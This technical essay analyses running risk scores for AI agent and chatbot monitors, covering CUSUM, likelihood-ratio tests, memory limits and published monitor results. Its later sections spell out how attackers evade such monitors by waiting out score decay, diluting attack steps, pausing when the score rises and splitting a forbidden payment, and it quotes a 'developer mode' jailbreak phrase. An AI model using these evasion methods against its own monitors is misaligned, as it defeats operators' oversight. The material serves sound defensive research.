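Many monitors keep a running risk score, a single number that rises after suspicious steps and may fall after harmless ones. A single score was not enough in the customer-file example, but under some conditions one number preserves everything useful in a history of any length. Statisticians worked out these conditions decades ago.

### Why a sum can replace the history

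Suppose each step gives the monitor an observation x, such as whether a classifier flagged the step. In normal use x has probability f₀(x), and in an attack it has probability f₁(x). The monitor has both distributions. The steps are independent, meaning that if we know whether a session is normal or an attack, its earlier observations don't help predict the next one.

The probability of a whole history is then the product of the probabilities of its steps. Dividing its probability under attack by its probability in normal use gives another product, with one factor f₁(x)/f₀(x) per step. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, to which each step adds its log-likelihood ratio, ln(f₁(x)/f₀(x)), measured in nats. This term is positive if the observation is more common in attacks and negative if it is more common in normal use.

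By Bayes' rule, the odds that the session is an attack equal the odds before any observation times e raised to this sum. Two histories with the same sum therefore give the same odds, even if one has fifty steps and the other five. If the same observations then follow both histories, the odds remain equal because the same terms are added to both sums. A monitor that decides by these odds can discard the history and keep only the sum, which statisticians call a sufficient statistic.

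This works because the monitor only has to decide which of two known distributions produced the steps. In the customer-file example, it had to determine which file the agent had copied, and it can't do that from the sum.

### Wald's test

In the 1940s, Abraham Wald turned the sum into a test with two thresholds. The tester adds up log-likelihood ratios and declares an attack if the sum reaches the upper threshold first, or a normal session if it reaches the lower one first. For a false-alarm probability near α and a miss probability near β, the upper threshold is ln((1−β)/α) and the lower one is ln(β/(1−α)). With α = 1% and β = 10%, these are about 4.5 and −2.3. The formulas are approximate because the sum usually jumps past a threshold instead of landing on it. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average, either for attacks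 or for normal sessions.

The test assumes that a session is either normal or an attack from start to finish. But an agent may work normally for an hour and then open a web page with a hidden instruction, and by then the test may have already classified the session as normal. Removing the lower threshold doesn't help much, because the sum keeps falling during normal work and an attack must first offset that decrease before the sum can reach the upper threshold.

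### Page's CUSUM

In 1954, E. S. Page proposed a score that never falls below zero. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, starts at W₀ = 0 and follows the rule

Wₙ₊₁ = max(0, Wₙ + ln(f₁(xₙ₊₁)/f₀(xₙ₊₁))).

The monitor raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold h. *Quickest Change Detection* shows that W always equals the largest sum of log-likelihood ratios from any past step up to the present, or zero if every such sum is negative. Tracking this one number therefore replaces a search over every step at which the attack might have begun.

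Gary Lorden gave CUSUM its theoretical basis in 1971. Lorden compared detectors that average at least γ steps before a false alarm, measuring each one's average detection delay for the least favorable starting step and the least favorable observations before it. Lorden proved that CUSUM approaches the shortest possible delay as γ grows, and George Moustakides proved in 1986 that it is exactly optimal for every γ above 1. *A Numerical Approach to Performance Analysis of Quickest Change-Point Detection Procedures* (2009) reviews both results, which require independent observations with one fixed distribution before the change and another after it.

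Other measures of delay lead to other scores, which can also be single numbers. If the attack has the same known chance of starting at each step, the best score is the probability that it has already started. The Shiryaev-Roberts score uses the rule Rₙ₊₁ = (1 + Rₙ) × f₁(xₙ₊₁)/f₀(xₙ₊₁), which adds up the evidence for all possible starting steps instead of using only the step with the strongest evidence. This score is close to optimal under a measure that is milder than Lorden's because it averages over the observations before the attack.

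### What a weak flag can catch

Suppose a flag fires on 5% of normal steps and 15% of attack steps. A flagged step adds ln 3, or about 1.10 nats, to the score, and an unflagged step subtracts about 0.11. During an attack, the score rises on average by 0.15 × 1.10 − 0.85 × 0.11, or about 0.07 nats per step. During normal use, it falls by about 0.05 per step. Without the reset at zero, the score would be around −51 after a thousand normal steps, and it would take more than 700 attack steps on average to bring it back to zero.

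A threshold of ln γ guarantees an average of at least γ steps before a false alarm. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses this rule to decide when a language model can stop reasoning. For γ = 10,000 the threshold is 9.2, which allows at most about one false alarm per 200 fifty-step sessions. Detection then takes about 9.2/0.07, or 131 steps. A monitor with more memory could not detect attacks much faster, because the shortest possible delay for any method approaches this ratio as false alarms become rare.

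Suppose an attack takes only six steps and the flag fires on all of them. Starting from zero, the score reaches 6.6, below the threshold of 9.2, so the monitor misses the attack. A monitor that kept the full record of flags would calculate the same likelihood ratio, 3⁶ = 729, and would also miss the attack at the same threshold. Six flags are too little evidence to reach the threshold, whether the monitor keeps the full record or only the score.

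The threshold is too cautious. In this example, the true average time to a false alarm is several hundred thousand steps. A threshold of 6.5 would still keep that average above 10,000 steps, and six flags in a row would then raise an alarm. But an attack of this kind triggers the flag on all six steps only about once in 88,000 attempts, and 38% of the time it triggers no flags at all.

Improving the flag helps far more than improving the threshold. If the flag fired on 1% of normal steps and 60% of attack steps, each attack step would add an average of about 2.1 nats to the risk score, and the monitor would detect the attack in four or five steps.

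### When the summary has to grow

One number is enough when both distributions are known, whatever their shape. If the monitor knows only the general form of a distribution, it may need more. In 1935 and 1936, Georges Darmois, Edwin Pitman and Bernard Koopman worked out which families of distributions allow a summary of fixed size. The Pitman-Koopman-Darmois theorem applies to independent observations, under some smoothness conditions, when the unknown parameter θ doesn't affect which values are possible. It proves that only exponential families have a sufficient statistic that stays the same size as observations accumulate. In an exponential family, one can write the log of the density as

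ln f(x) = a(θ) + b(x) + c₁(θ)T₁(x) + … + cₖ(θ)Tₖ(x).

The monitor then needs only the number of steps and a running total for each of the k functions T.

If the flag rate is unknown, for example, the monitor keeps the number of flags and the number of steps. For a bell curve with unknown mean and variance, it keeps the number of observations, their sum and the sum of their squares. If each observation falls into one of ten categories, ten counts are enough. The Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails, isn't an exponential family when its center is unknown, and the monitor must keep every observation. The restriction on possible values matters too, because for numbers spread evenly between zero and an unknown maximum, the count and the largest number so far are enough, even though this isn't an exponential family.

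If risk scores are continuous and an attacker mixes normal and attack steps in an unknown proportion, the distribution of scores usually falls outside these families, and then no fixed-size summary is lossless. A designer can round the scores to ten levels and keep a count for each, which loses only the information that rounding removes. The smoothness conditions rule out packing a whole history into the digits of one very long number, which would save no memory anyway.

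### Running scores in chat monitors

Most published tests of running scores use conversations with a chat model, so a step is one turn. *SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses CUSUM. *Peak + Accumulation* (Corll, 2026) scores conversations with a fixed formula that needs no language model. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) studies "Conversational Risk Accumulation" and compares a weighted sum of three signals with a small recurrent neural network.

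| Monitor | Test data | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDream | Conversations of about five turns | 88.7% | 7.9% |
| Peak + Accumulation | 588 attacks, 10,066 harmless conversations | 90.8% | 1.2% |
| Conversational Risk Accumulation, weighted sum | 240 eight-turn conversations, half of them attacks | 90% (target) | 66.7% |
| Conversational Risk Accumulation, recurrent network | The same 240 | 90% (target) | 0.8% |

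The test data differ too much to rank the three projects against one another.

SafeDream tries to predict jailbreaks, in which a user talks a model out of its safety training. Before each reply, it reads the internal activations of the chat model, Qwen2.5-7B, and condenses them into 69 numbers. A small network converts these into a risk r between 0 and 1. The monitor takes the log-odds, ln(r/(1−r)), subtracts their average in harmless conversations, and adds the result to a CUSUM score. When the score is close to the threshold, the monitor simulates eight attack continuations and eight harmless ones, each three turns long. It raises an early alarm if the attack continuations score much higher.

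On the largest test set, XGuard-Train, SafeDream's alarm came on average 1.11 turns before the first harmful reply. Yan and colleagues count a reply as harmful if at least two of three classifiers flag it. When one classifier was enough, the alarm came on average 1.53 turns after the first harmful reply, still earlier than the other methods' alarms in that comparison.

Removing the CUSUM step raised the share of attacks caught from 88.7% to 93.8% and triggered alarms 0.38 turns earlier, but it raised the false-alarm rate from 7.9% to 13.8%. A stricter threshold would also reduce false alarms while missing more attacks and delaying alarms. Yan and colleagues don't compare the two versions at the same false-alarm rate, so it is unclear how much accumulating the score helps.

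Corll's formula is meant for proxies, programs that sit between an application and a language model and have milliseconds to decide whether to block a request. The proxy searches each user message for suspicious phrases in several categories, such as "you are now in developer mode", and scores that turn by adding up the hand-set weights of the categories that match. The conversation's score is the highest score of any turn, plus 0.45 times the share of turns with a match, plus 0.15 for each category after the first. The formula also adds bonuses for steadily rising scores and for near-identical messages. The proxy blocks the request if the total reaches 0.7.

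Corll designed this formula to replace a weighted average, which can never exceed the highest score being averaged. Four turns that each score 0.5 average 0.5, the same as one such turn, whereas the new formula gives the four turns 0.95.

The 90.8% detection rate is probably inflated. Corll assembled 579 of the 588 attacks from phrases sorted by the detector's own categories. Raising the factor for repeated matches from 0.375 to 0.4 also produces an artificial jump in detection, from 77.4% to 89.8%, because a whole group of constructed attacks with a peak of 0.3 then lands exactly on the threshold. Corll says the final results come from separate held-out data, but the numbers of conversations and the results are the same as those listed for the tuning experiment.

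Corll's formula caught none of the attacks in SafeMTData, a collection in which attackers escalate gradually in innocuous language. The phrases the formula matches never appear there, so it has nothing to accumulate. SafeDream reached an AUROC of 0.915 on the same collection. AUROC is the probability that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless conversation, so 0.5 is chance.

In the third project, Mishra and colleagues compute a weighted sum of drift from the opening topic, the amount of sensitive information disclosed, and any decline in the model's refusals, then take its highest value over the conversation. This score has an AUROC of 0.598, against 0.993 for the recurrent network, which carries 256 numbers from turn to turn. The gap seems at first to show that one number is not enough.

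But the weighted sum did very well on two of the three attack types, with AUROCs of 0.985 and 1.000. On the third, in which an attacker gathers personal details piece by piece, it scored 0.159, far worse than chance. The name-detection software found more names in the harmless conversations, which were about public figures such as Marie Curie and Alan Turing, than in the attacks, which used fictional targets. Most of the failure therefore comes from a bad input and is little evidence of how much memory the monitor needed. The network also received five inputs that the sum lacked, including the length of each reply and the number of newly mentioned names.

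The network's success also does not carry over easily to new kinds of attack. A variant designed to generalize averaged only 0.647 on a fifth attack type after training on four others. However, the network reached 0.919 on 972 conversations with human-written attacks after training only on synthetic conversations.

A high AUROC doesn't guarantee a usable alarm. One version of the network, which received no information about disclosures or refusals, ranked every attack above every harmless conversation. But its scores were so close together that the threshold chosen on other data flagged every harmless conversation too. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) cites a similar finding from PrefixGuard, a monitor tested on four agent benchmarks, that good ranking need not produce useful first alerts at low false-alarm rates.

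### Limits on false alarms per run

CUSUM's guarantee is about the average number of steps before a false alarm. An operator may instead prefer to limit the share of harmless runs that the monitor ever interrupts, which the running likelihood ratio also makes possible. In normal use, f₁(x)/f₀(x) has an expected value of 1 at each step, so the running product does too. By Ville's inequality, the product then reaches 1/α in at most a fraction α of harmless runs, however long they last. For a limit of 1%, the monitor raises an alarm when the product reaches 100, or equivalently when its logarithm reaches 4.6. The same guarantee holds for any e-process, which is a non-negative running score whose expected value in normal use is at most 1 no matter when one stops.

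*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) applies this to agents. After each step, a second model, the verifier, scores how likely the agent is to complete its task correctly. A separate classifier, trained for each step number, then estimates the likelihood ratio from all the scores so far, without treating them as independent. The monitor therefore has to keep every score, but not the transcript.

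The guarantee can fail when the ratios are estimated, so the method sets its threshold from past successful runs. It takes the highest ratio in each run and places the threshold above nearly all of these values. With the settings Sadhuka and colleagues use, this requires at least 116 successful runs for a 5% limit and 765 for a 1% limit. With fewer runs, the method never raises an alarm.

On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several lookups, the limit on false alarms was 40% of successful runs. The method stopped 78% of failing runs and 31% of successful ones. Using 0.4 as a cutoff on the verifier's raw scores stopped 84% of failing runs but also 60% of successful ones. Recalibrating the scores, so that 0.4 meant a 40% chance of success, did not keep false alarms within the limit either. A failure in these tests is a wrong answer, with no attacker involved, and a 40% limit is far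 too loose for a security monitor.

A simpler method often works about as well. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) use a monitor that raises an alarm as soon as the verifier's latest score falls below a fixed threshold. They set the threshold by risk control, which uses labeled past runs to keep the expected share of false alarms, or a high-probability bound on it, below a chosen limit.

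The method of Sadhuka and colleagues caught the most attacks in conversations where people tried to get harmful answers from a model, but the simple threshold raised its alarms earlier. Every method caught fewer than 80% of these attacks. On FineHarm, a set of single exchanges, the simple threshold caught the most attacks, and it caught nearly all of them, using a verifier trained for that data. The threshold rule stores almost nothing between steps, but the verifier rereads the whole conversation each time. If its latest score already reflects the history well, adding earlier scores helps little.

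*ToolChain-CRC* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) applies risk control to whole agent runs with retrieval and tool use. It combines the step risks S₁, S₂ and so on into 1 − (1−S₁)(1−S₂)…, which would be the probability of at least one failure if the steps were independent. This is equivalent to keeping a running sum, since the logarithm of one minus the combined risk is the sum of ln(1−S) over the steps. No step can lower the combined risk. Fifty steps with a risk of 0.05 each bring it to 0.92, so a long harmless run eventually looks dangerous.

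In their first simulation, document retrieval and tools become less reliable partway through. After the change, a check of the final answer alone accepted a failed run 10.4% of the time, above the 8% target. The check on whole runs reduced this to 0.6%, but intervened in 67.7% of all runs. In their other tests, it intervened in about 58% to 90% of runs. These tests cover faulty retrieval and tools, not attacks.

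A guaranteed limit on false alarms depends only on harmless runs, so attackers can't break it by changing their methods, though a change in the agent's ordinary work could break it. A limit on missed attacks holds only if future attacks resemble those in the calibration data, and attackers have a strong incentive to make theirs different.

### Do model-produced scores fit the theory?

Yan and colleagues justify using CUSUM by its proven optimality, but the proofs assume independent observations. Sadhuka and colleagues write that verifier scores are generally not independent across steps. In SafeDream's own results, shuffling the turns lowered AUROC from 0.908 to 0.633. This also suggests dependence, because the order of independent turns wouldn't carry information.

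A running score can raise false alarms by counting the same evidence repeatedly. Suppose the flag with the 5% and 15% rates comes from a model that rereads the transcript at each step and, after its first flag, flags every later step for the same reason. In normal use, the first flag arrives after 20 steps on average, and eight more steps bring the score to 9.9, above the threshold of 9.2. The average time to a false alarm falls from several hundred thousand steps to 28.

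When observations depend on earlier ones, each term in the sum has to compare the probabilities of the new observation given everything observed before it, so that the sum still equals the log-likelihood ratio of the whole history. *Quickest Change Detection* reports that a version of CUSUM built this way is close to optimal when false alarms are rare. But the monitor then has to remember whatever those probabilities depend on, which could be just the last observation, stored alongside the sum, or the whole transcript. SafeDream's prediction network reads all the earlier safety states, so it has to store much more than its CUSUM score.

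The theory also requires true log-likelihood ratios. A well-calibrated classifier's log-odds equal the log-likelihood ratio plus a constant that depends on how common attacks were in its training data, so subtracting that constant gives the log-likelihood ratio. SafeDream instead subtracts the average log-odds in harmless conversations, which makes its increments average zero in normal use, whereas true log-likelihood ratios average below zero. Without that negative average, the mean time to a false alarm grows only with the square of the threshold, rather than exponentially as in the theory. The difference hardly matters over five turns, but it would over an agent's thousands of steps.

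Even a correct ratio can become wrong when ordinary work changes. In the 5% and 15% example, once the flag fires on more than about 9% of harmless steps, the score tends to rise even without an attack. At 10%, the monitor raises a false alarm every few hundred steps.

Because attack data are often scarce, *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) sets its thresholds using only healthy runs. It keeps separate CUSUM scores for the content of the agent's output, the model's uncertainty and the record of the agent's actions. It uses the highest score because averaging would dilute a change that shows up in only one. However, the optimality proofs don't apply without a model of the attack.

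*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) compares how quickly trained detectors notice that a language model has started making things up with the theoretical limit. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the minimum delay is about 1.3 tokens (word fragments). A recurrent network that works like a learned CUSUM took 11 to 13 tokens, counting only the cases it caught, and a detector that scored each token separately took 31. Accumulating evidence shortened the delay considerably, but it was still eight to ten times the minimum.

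Finally, Lorden's measure of delay assumes that the change lasts until the alarm. The six-step attack ends long before then, and a method that minimizes the delay for lasting changes may not be the best at catching brief ones. Attackers also choose f₁, so they can favor steps that add almost nothing to the score because they are about as common in normal work as in attacks.

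## How a running score loses an attack

A running score fails whenever two histories with the same score require different decisions. Attackers can also lower the score by waiting or by mixing in harmless work. Most of the examples below use a monitor that scores each step without rereading earlier ones.

### Order disappears in a sum

Suppose a monitor adds 0.3 to a running score when an agent reads a secret file and 0.5 when it uploads a file, and raises an alarm at 0.8. An agent that reads the secret and then uploads a file reaches 0.8. So does an agent that uploads its daily report and then reads the secret, even though it never uploads the secret. Changing the scores or the threshold can't separate the two cases, because the sum is the same in either order.

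If the monitor shrinks the old total by a tenth before adding each new step, order matters. Reading then uploading gives 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.77, while uploading then reading gives 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.75, so a threshold of 0.76 separates them. But the score depends on how recent each step is, which the attacker controls. Adding one routine step between the reading and the upload lowers the attack's score to 0.743, below the harmless session's 0.75.

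CUSUM's reset at zero also makes it sensitive to order, but only when unsuspicious steps bring the score down to zero. If reading and uploading both raise the score and one directly follows the other, CUSUM gives the same result in either order. A finite automaton can tell the two orders apart with one bit that records whether the agent has read the secret.

### Combinations that no set of scores can single out

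Turning off logging, obtaining administrator rights and connecting to an unknown machine may be dangerous only in combination. If each action scores 1, the monitor needs a threshold of 3 or lower to catch all three together. But three connections to unknown machines also score 3, and so do thirty unrelated warnings worth 0.1 each. Changing the scores can't fix this, because three repeats of the highest-scoring action always total at least as much as one of each.

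The monitor could count each kind of action only once, which takes three bits here. Corll's bonus for new categories works similarly and requires storing which categories have appeared.

Some combinations defeat a sum even when nothing repeats. In the example of the assistant with clients X and Y, an attack consists of reading one client's file and writing to the other. Let r be the score for reading a client's file and w the score for writing to a client. With an alarm threshold of h, the monitor needs

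r(X) + w(Y) ≥ h and r(Y) + w(X) ≥ h

to catch both attacks, and

r(X) + w(X) < h and r(Y) + w(Y) < h

to leave harmless work alone. The first line implies that the four scores total at least 2h, and the second implies that they total less than 2h. No set of scores can satisfy both, so more training data or better tuning won't help, although one bit of memory is enough.

### Waiting for the score to fall

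Designers often let a score decay so that old, minor signals don't restrict an agent forever. *OpenClaw PRISM* (Li, 2026) describes a security layer for agents in which each risk entry has an expiry time. As a session's risk rises, the layer first adds a warning to the agent's prompt, then blocks high-risk tools, and finally stops the agent from starting sub-agents. An attacker who knows the expiry time can wait until the restrictions lift.

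Wu and colleagues calculate the wait for a score that decays by a fixed factor. Their agent works through tasks in repeated iterations, and the monitor updates its score R once per iteration:

Rᵢ = max(rᵢ, γRᵢ₋₁).

Here rᵢ is the risk found in the current iteration and γ is a decay factor between 0 and 1. A gate blocks sensitive tasks while R is at least θ.

Suppose the monitor finds evidence of size ρ, which is at least θ and becomes the new score, and then finds nothing more. After k quiet iterations the score is γᵏρ, so the gate reopens once γᵏρ < θ. Taking logarithms gives k > ln(ρ/θ)/ln(1/γ). The attacker therefore has to wait

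k* = ⌊ln(ρ/θ)/ln(1/γ)⌋ + 1

iterations, where the brackets mean rounding down.

With evidence of 0.8, a decay factor of 0.7 and a gate at 0.5, the fraction is 0.470/0.357, or about 1.3, so the gate reopens after two quiet iterations. The score is 0.56 after the first and 0.392 after the second. Evidence of 0.7 would fall to 0.49 after one quiet iteration, so decay would then protect no better than erasing the score after every iteration.

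Slower decay lengthens the wait, but even with a factor of 0.99 the wait is only 47 iterations. It doesn't grow with the length of the run, so a single detection protects only a small part of a run with thousands of iterations.

An attacker can also avoid closing the gate. This rule keeps the larger of the old and new risks, so ten iterations with a risk of 0.4 leave the score at 0.4. A version that adds each new risk to the decayed total would eventually exceed 0.5 if every iteration had a risk of 0.2. But if the attacker alternates these with zero-risk iterations, the total never exceeds 0.2/(1 − 0.7²), or about 0.39.

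### Testing the wait, and the price of never forgetting

Wu and colleagues tested their formula on 200 tasks from Agent-SafetyBench, a collection of simulated agent tasks. In each ten-iteration run, the monitor received one risk observation of 0.8. One, two or four quiet iterations followed, and then a task that the gate should still have blocked. They changed only the rule for updating the score. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

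| Rule for the score | One quiet iteration | Two | Four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts afresh each iteration | 97.5% | 95.5% | 97.5% |
| Decays by a factor of 0.7 | 0.0% | 97.0% | 97.5% |
| Never decays after the evidence | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

As the formula predicts, the decaying score stopped every attack after one quiet iteration, but after two quiet iterations it stopped none of the attacks that reached the gate. In matching runs without the risk observation, the agent completed the final task 95.5% to 97.5% of the time under every rule.

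The test checks the arithmetic but doesn't measure how often real attackers would wait. The blocked task is ordinary and contains no malicious text. It counts as an attack only because the policy requires the earlier evidence to still apply. The score also can't stop attacks by itself. When the team removed the component that enforces limits based on it, attack success returned to 97%.

The score in the last row stops decaying only after a violation that fixed rules can recognize, such as tampering with stored memory, forging the source of a task or resubmitting rejected work. Wu and colleagues call this a latch. A high risk score doesn't trigger the latch, so an attacker who avoids such violations can still wait for the score to fall.

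An attacker may also trigger the latch on purpose to stop legitimate work. In a separate test where this was the adversary's only aim, LoopHarness fully completed none of its runs, while the defenses without a latch fully completed 91 to 100%. LoopHarness also recorded no forced halts, which would have alerted the operator. It completed all ordinary clean runs, so the latch does this damage only after something triggers it.

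Wu and colleagues conclude that a latch needs an explicit clearance step, which LoopHarness lacks. Clearance would have to be authenticated and apply only to specific work. The wait would then last until a reviewer cleared the work, so an attacker couldn't end it with quiet iterations.

### Attacks weaker than the monitor expects

A CUSUM score can fall during an attack even without deliberate decay. The monitor in the earlier example is set up for a flag rate of 5% on normal steps and 15% on attack steps. If the attacker mixes three attack steps with every seven harmless ones in random order, the flag fires on 8% of all steps.

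At that rate the score falls by about 0.014 per step on average. It rises on average only when more than about 9.2% of steps are flagged, so an attacker can make up to about 42% of the steps attack steps and still keep the average change negative. While the score is falling on average, only an unusual cluster of flags can raise an alarm. With the threshold of 9.2, I estimate that an alarm takes about 2,200 steps, including about 660 attack steps, compared with about 130 for the undiluted attack.

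Part of this delay is unavoidable because diluted evidence is weaker. Even a CUSUM tuned for a flag rate of 8% would take about 850 steps at the same false-alarm rate. The rest of the delay comes from tuning the CUSUM for the wrong attack, and it grows as the operator lowers the false-alarm rate.

Zhou, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Many Steps into One*, work out how fast it grows. They study when an agent should stop trusting a stored answer that may be out of date, but their theorem covers any score that adds a bounded amount per observation and resets at zero. The theorem makes the same assumptions about the observations as the optimality proofs for CUSUM. Let A be the average number of steps before a false alarm.

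| Average movement of the score after the change | Detection delay as A grows |
|---|---|
| Rises | Proportional to ln A |
| Stays level | Proportional to (ln A)² |
| Falls | Proportional to a power of A |

If the score tends to rise during an attack, it climbs steadily to the threshold. If it has no trend, it reaches the threshold through random fluctuation, in a time proportional to the square of the distance. If it tends to fall, it reaches the threshold only through a rare run of chance increases, much as in a false alarm. For the diluted attack, the delay grows as the time between false alarms raised to a power of about 0.25, so making false alarms 10,000 times rarer would multiply the delay by about ten. For the undiluted attack, the same change would add only about 130 steps.

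The same problem affects simple point systems, many of which add one point for each bad result and subtract one for each good result. Zhou and colleagues show that if 5% of results are normally bad, this counter is a CUSUM tuned for a jump to 95%. If the rate rises only to 25%, the counter falls on average and the detection delay grows as A to the power 0.373. Adding seven points for a bad result and subtracting one for a good result detected this change in 41 steps when A was about 160,000, 5.7 times faster than equal weights. When A was about 3 million, it took 54 steps and was 13 times faster.

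Counters without a reset do worse, because later bad results must first cancel out the earlier good ones. Zhou and colleagues replayed 156 cases in which a stored answer had gone out of date. Two such counters, modeled on existing agent memory systems, left about half of the outdated answers in use at the end, compared with 2% for a CUSUM with properly chosen weights. An attacker could exploit this by having the agent do harmless work first.

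If the designer knows only a range of possible attack strengths, Zhou and colleagues recommend tuning for the weakest one. That limits the worst delay but makes the monitor react somewhat more slowly to strong attacks.

### Searching over every strength and starting step

Romano, Eckley and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Online Changepoint Detection via Functional Pruning CUSUM Statistics*, warn that CUSUM can have almost no power to detect changes less than half the assumed size. A generalized likelihood-ratio test needs no assumed size. For each step at which the attack might have begun, it finds the attack strength that best explains what followed.

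For a possible starting step followed by a flagged and b unflagged steps, the best-fitting flag rate is p = a/(a + b), provided that this is above the normal 5%. The evidence for an attack is then

a ln(p/0.05) + b ln((1 − p)/0.95),

and the monitor uses the highest value over all starting steps.

This test also helps with short, strong attacks. Six flags in a row gave a CUSUM score of only 6.6, because CUSUM was set for a flag rate of 15%. The generalized test can fit a rate of 100%, which gives a score of 6 ln 20, or about 18. It needs a higher threshold to keep the same false-alarm rate, because the more explanations it tries, the more likely one is to fit harmless data by chance.

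A naive search keeps a pair of counts for every past step. FOCuS, the method of Romano and colleagues, gives the same answer with far fewer counts. For any given attack strength, each new observation changes the evidence for all earlier starting steps by the same amount. So if a starting step has less evidence than some other starting step at every strength, it always will, and the monitor can delete it.

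Romano and colleagues prove that, with independent noise and no change, an average of at most ln T + 1 starting steps remain after T observations, which is fewer than 15 after a million observations. With one undetected change, the bound is 2(ln(T/2) + 1), or about 28 for the same million.

FOCuS was developed for normally distributed data, but Ward, Romano and colleagues (2023) proved in *A Constant-per-Iteration Likelihood Ratio Test for Online Changepoint Detection* that the same deletion rule works for several other distributions, including yes-or-no flags. For each remaining starting step, the algorithm in *A Log-Linear Non-Parametric Online Changepoint Detection Algorithm based on Functional Pruning* (2023) stores how many steps since then were flagged and how many were not, and it raises one of these two counts at every new step. Fifteen pairs of 20-bit counts take 75 bytes.

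The bounds are averages, so the list can occasionally grow much longer. An attacker who can choose when flags fire might make it grow, for instance by slowly raising the flag rate. A monitor with a fixed memory limit can instead run several ordinary CUSUM scores, each tuned for a different strength. In simulations by Romano and colleagues, twenty such scores performed nearly as well as FOCuS, but ten left noticeable gaps between the strengths they covered.

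### A score stored in a few bits

So far the monitor has stored its scores precisely. A provider that tracks hundreds of millions of users might prefer to store each user's score as one of eight levels, which takes three bits. In 1970, Martin Hellman and Thomas Cover worked out how well a test can do with a fixed number of states.

Their problem is simpler than detecting when an attack begins, since every observation comes from the same source, which is either normal or an attack. Let q be the flag rate in normal use, p the higher rate in an attack, and S the number of states. When the two cases are equally likely beforehand, the long-run probability of error is at least

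1/(1 + γ^((S−1)/2)), where γ = p(1 − q)/(q(1 − p)).

With rates of 5% and 15%, γ is 0.1425/0.0425, or about 3.35. Eight states then give a floor of 1/(1 + 3.35^3.5), or about 1.4%.

| States | Memory | Lowest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 bit | 35% |
| 4 | 2 bits | 14% |
| 8 | 3 bits | 1.4% |
| 16 | 4 bits | 0.01% |

*Statistical Inference with Limited Memory* (Berg, Ordentlich and Shayevitz, 2023) outlines the proof. For each state, we divide the share of time the machine spends there in normal use by the share it spends there in an attack. If we sort the states by this ratio, neighboring ratios differ by at most a factor of γ, because γ measures the gap between the strongest single observation for an attack and the strongest one against it. The largest and smallest of the S ratios therefore differ by at most a factor of γ^(S−1).

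Let α be the false-alarm probability and β the miss probability. In the alarm states taken together, the ratio is α/(1 − β). In the others it is (1 − α)/β. These two values can't be further apart than the extremes, so

(1 − α)(1 − β)/(αβ) ≤ γ^(S−1).

Setting α equal to β and solving gives the floor.

Hellman and Cover's best machine arranges its states in a row. With yes-or-no flags, a flagged step moves it one state toward the attack end, and an unflagged step moves it one state back. At either end, it uses random numbers to leave only rarely, so it spends nearly all its time in the two end states, where the evidence is strongest. Because most steps go unflagged even in an attack, an unflagged step must be much less likely to move the machine off the attack end than a flagged step is to move it off the normal end, about 13 million times less likely in the eight-state example.

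That makes the machine so slow that, during an attack, it takes more than 300,000 steps on average to move from the normal end to the attack end. The floor applies to an endless stream, whereas short sessions are limited by how little evidence they contain. After fifty steps, even a monitor that knew the exact number of flags would be wrong about 11% of the time.

Random numbers can also lower the error rate. *Binary Hypothesis Testing with Deterministic Finite-Memory Decision Rules* (Berg, Ordentlich and Shayevitz, 2020) cites a proof that for any memory size, there are pairs of distributions for which every machine without randomness is wrong almost half the time, while a randomized one is almost always right. The paper also analyzes a simple machine without randomness that waits for a long run of either flagged or unflagged steps. By the paper's formula, with flag rates of 5% and 15%,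 this machine needs about eight times as many states (three more bits of memory) as the best randomized machine to reach the same very low error rate.

Hellman and Cover's lower bound on error applies to a machine that follows the same rules at every step. If the machine can change its rules based on a step number supplied from outside, three states are enough to make the error as small as desired. But the step number is information about the past, so under the strict definition it is part of the monitor's state, even if the monitor looks it up elsewhere. A monitor that keeps its own count needs about 20 bits to reach a million.

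### When the attacker can see the score

The floor so far assumes that the flag rate is constant during an attack. *Memory Constrained Adversarial Hypothesis Testing* (Managoli and Prabhakaran, 2026) lets an adversary choose each observation's distribution from a permitted set, after seeing all earlier observations and detector states. There is one set for normal use and another for attacks.

This knowledge helps the adversary surprisingly little. Managoli and Prabhakaran prove that, with at most one extra state, the detector can do as well against this adversary as it could against one who always uses the pair of distributions that is hardest to tell apart. Their machine resembles Hellman and Cover's, but an observation that is only moderately suspicious is less likely to change its state.

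In the flag example, even the extra state is unnecessary. Suppose the flag rate is at most 5% in normal use and at least 15% in an attack. The hardest case is 5% against 15%, whatever state the detector is in. Managoli and Prabhakaran prove that the original floor is then exact, so eight states still allow an error rate of about 1.4%.

The result depends on the attacker keeping the flag rate at 15% or more on every step. Real attackers can pause and let the agent do harmless work, which lowers the rate to 5%. If the permitted set for attacks includes that rate, the two sets overlap, γ falls to 1, and the floor becomes 50% for any number of states. The detector can then do no better than guess, because the attacker may choose harmless steps forever.

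An attacker who did that would achieve nothing, so it is more practical to ask how much harm an attacker can do between pauses. Suppose an attacker can read the score of the CUSUM monitor, which has a threshold of 9.2. The attacker acts only while the score is below 4 and otherwise leaves the agent to its normal work. A single flag adds 1.10, so no attack step can trigger the alarm. It goes off only if several flags happen to cluster during the harmless steps. On average, the score rises by about 0.07 per attack step and falls by about 0.05 per harmless step, so the attacker can keep using roughly four in every ten steps for the attack.

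## Counters, budgets and finite automata

Counters, budgets and finite automata store facts, such as how much money has left the account or which file now holds customer data, instead of weighing evidence. Pausing doesn't help an attacker if the stored total never falls. If such a fact makes an action harmful, a few bits of state can be enough to stop it.

### A large payment in three parts

In *Paranoid Monitors*, Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) test monitors on an agent that replaces a forbidden $9,500 transfer with three transfers of $3,100, separated by harmless messages. A limit of $5,000 per transfer would stop the single payment but none of the three. A running total with the same limit stops the second transfer, which would bring the total to $6,200. The harmless messages don't change the total, however many there are.

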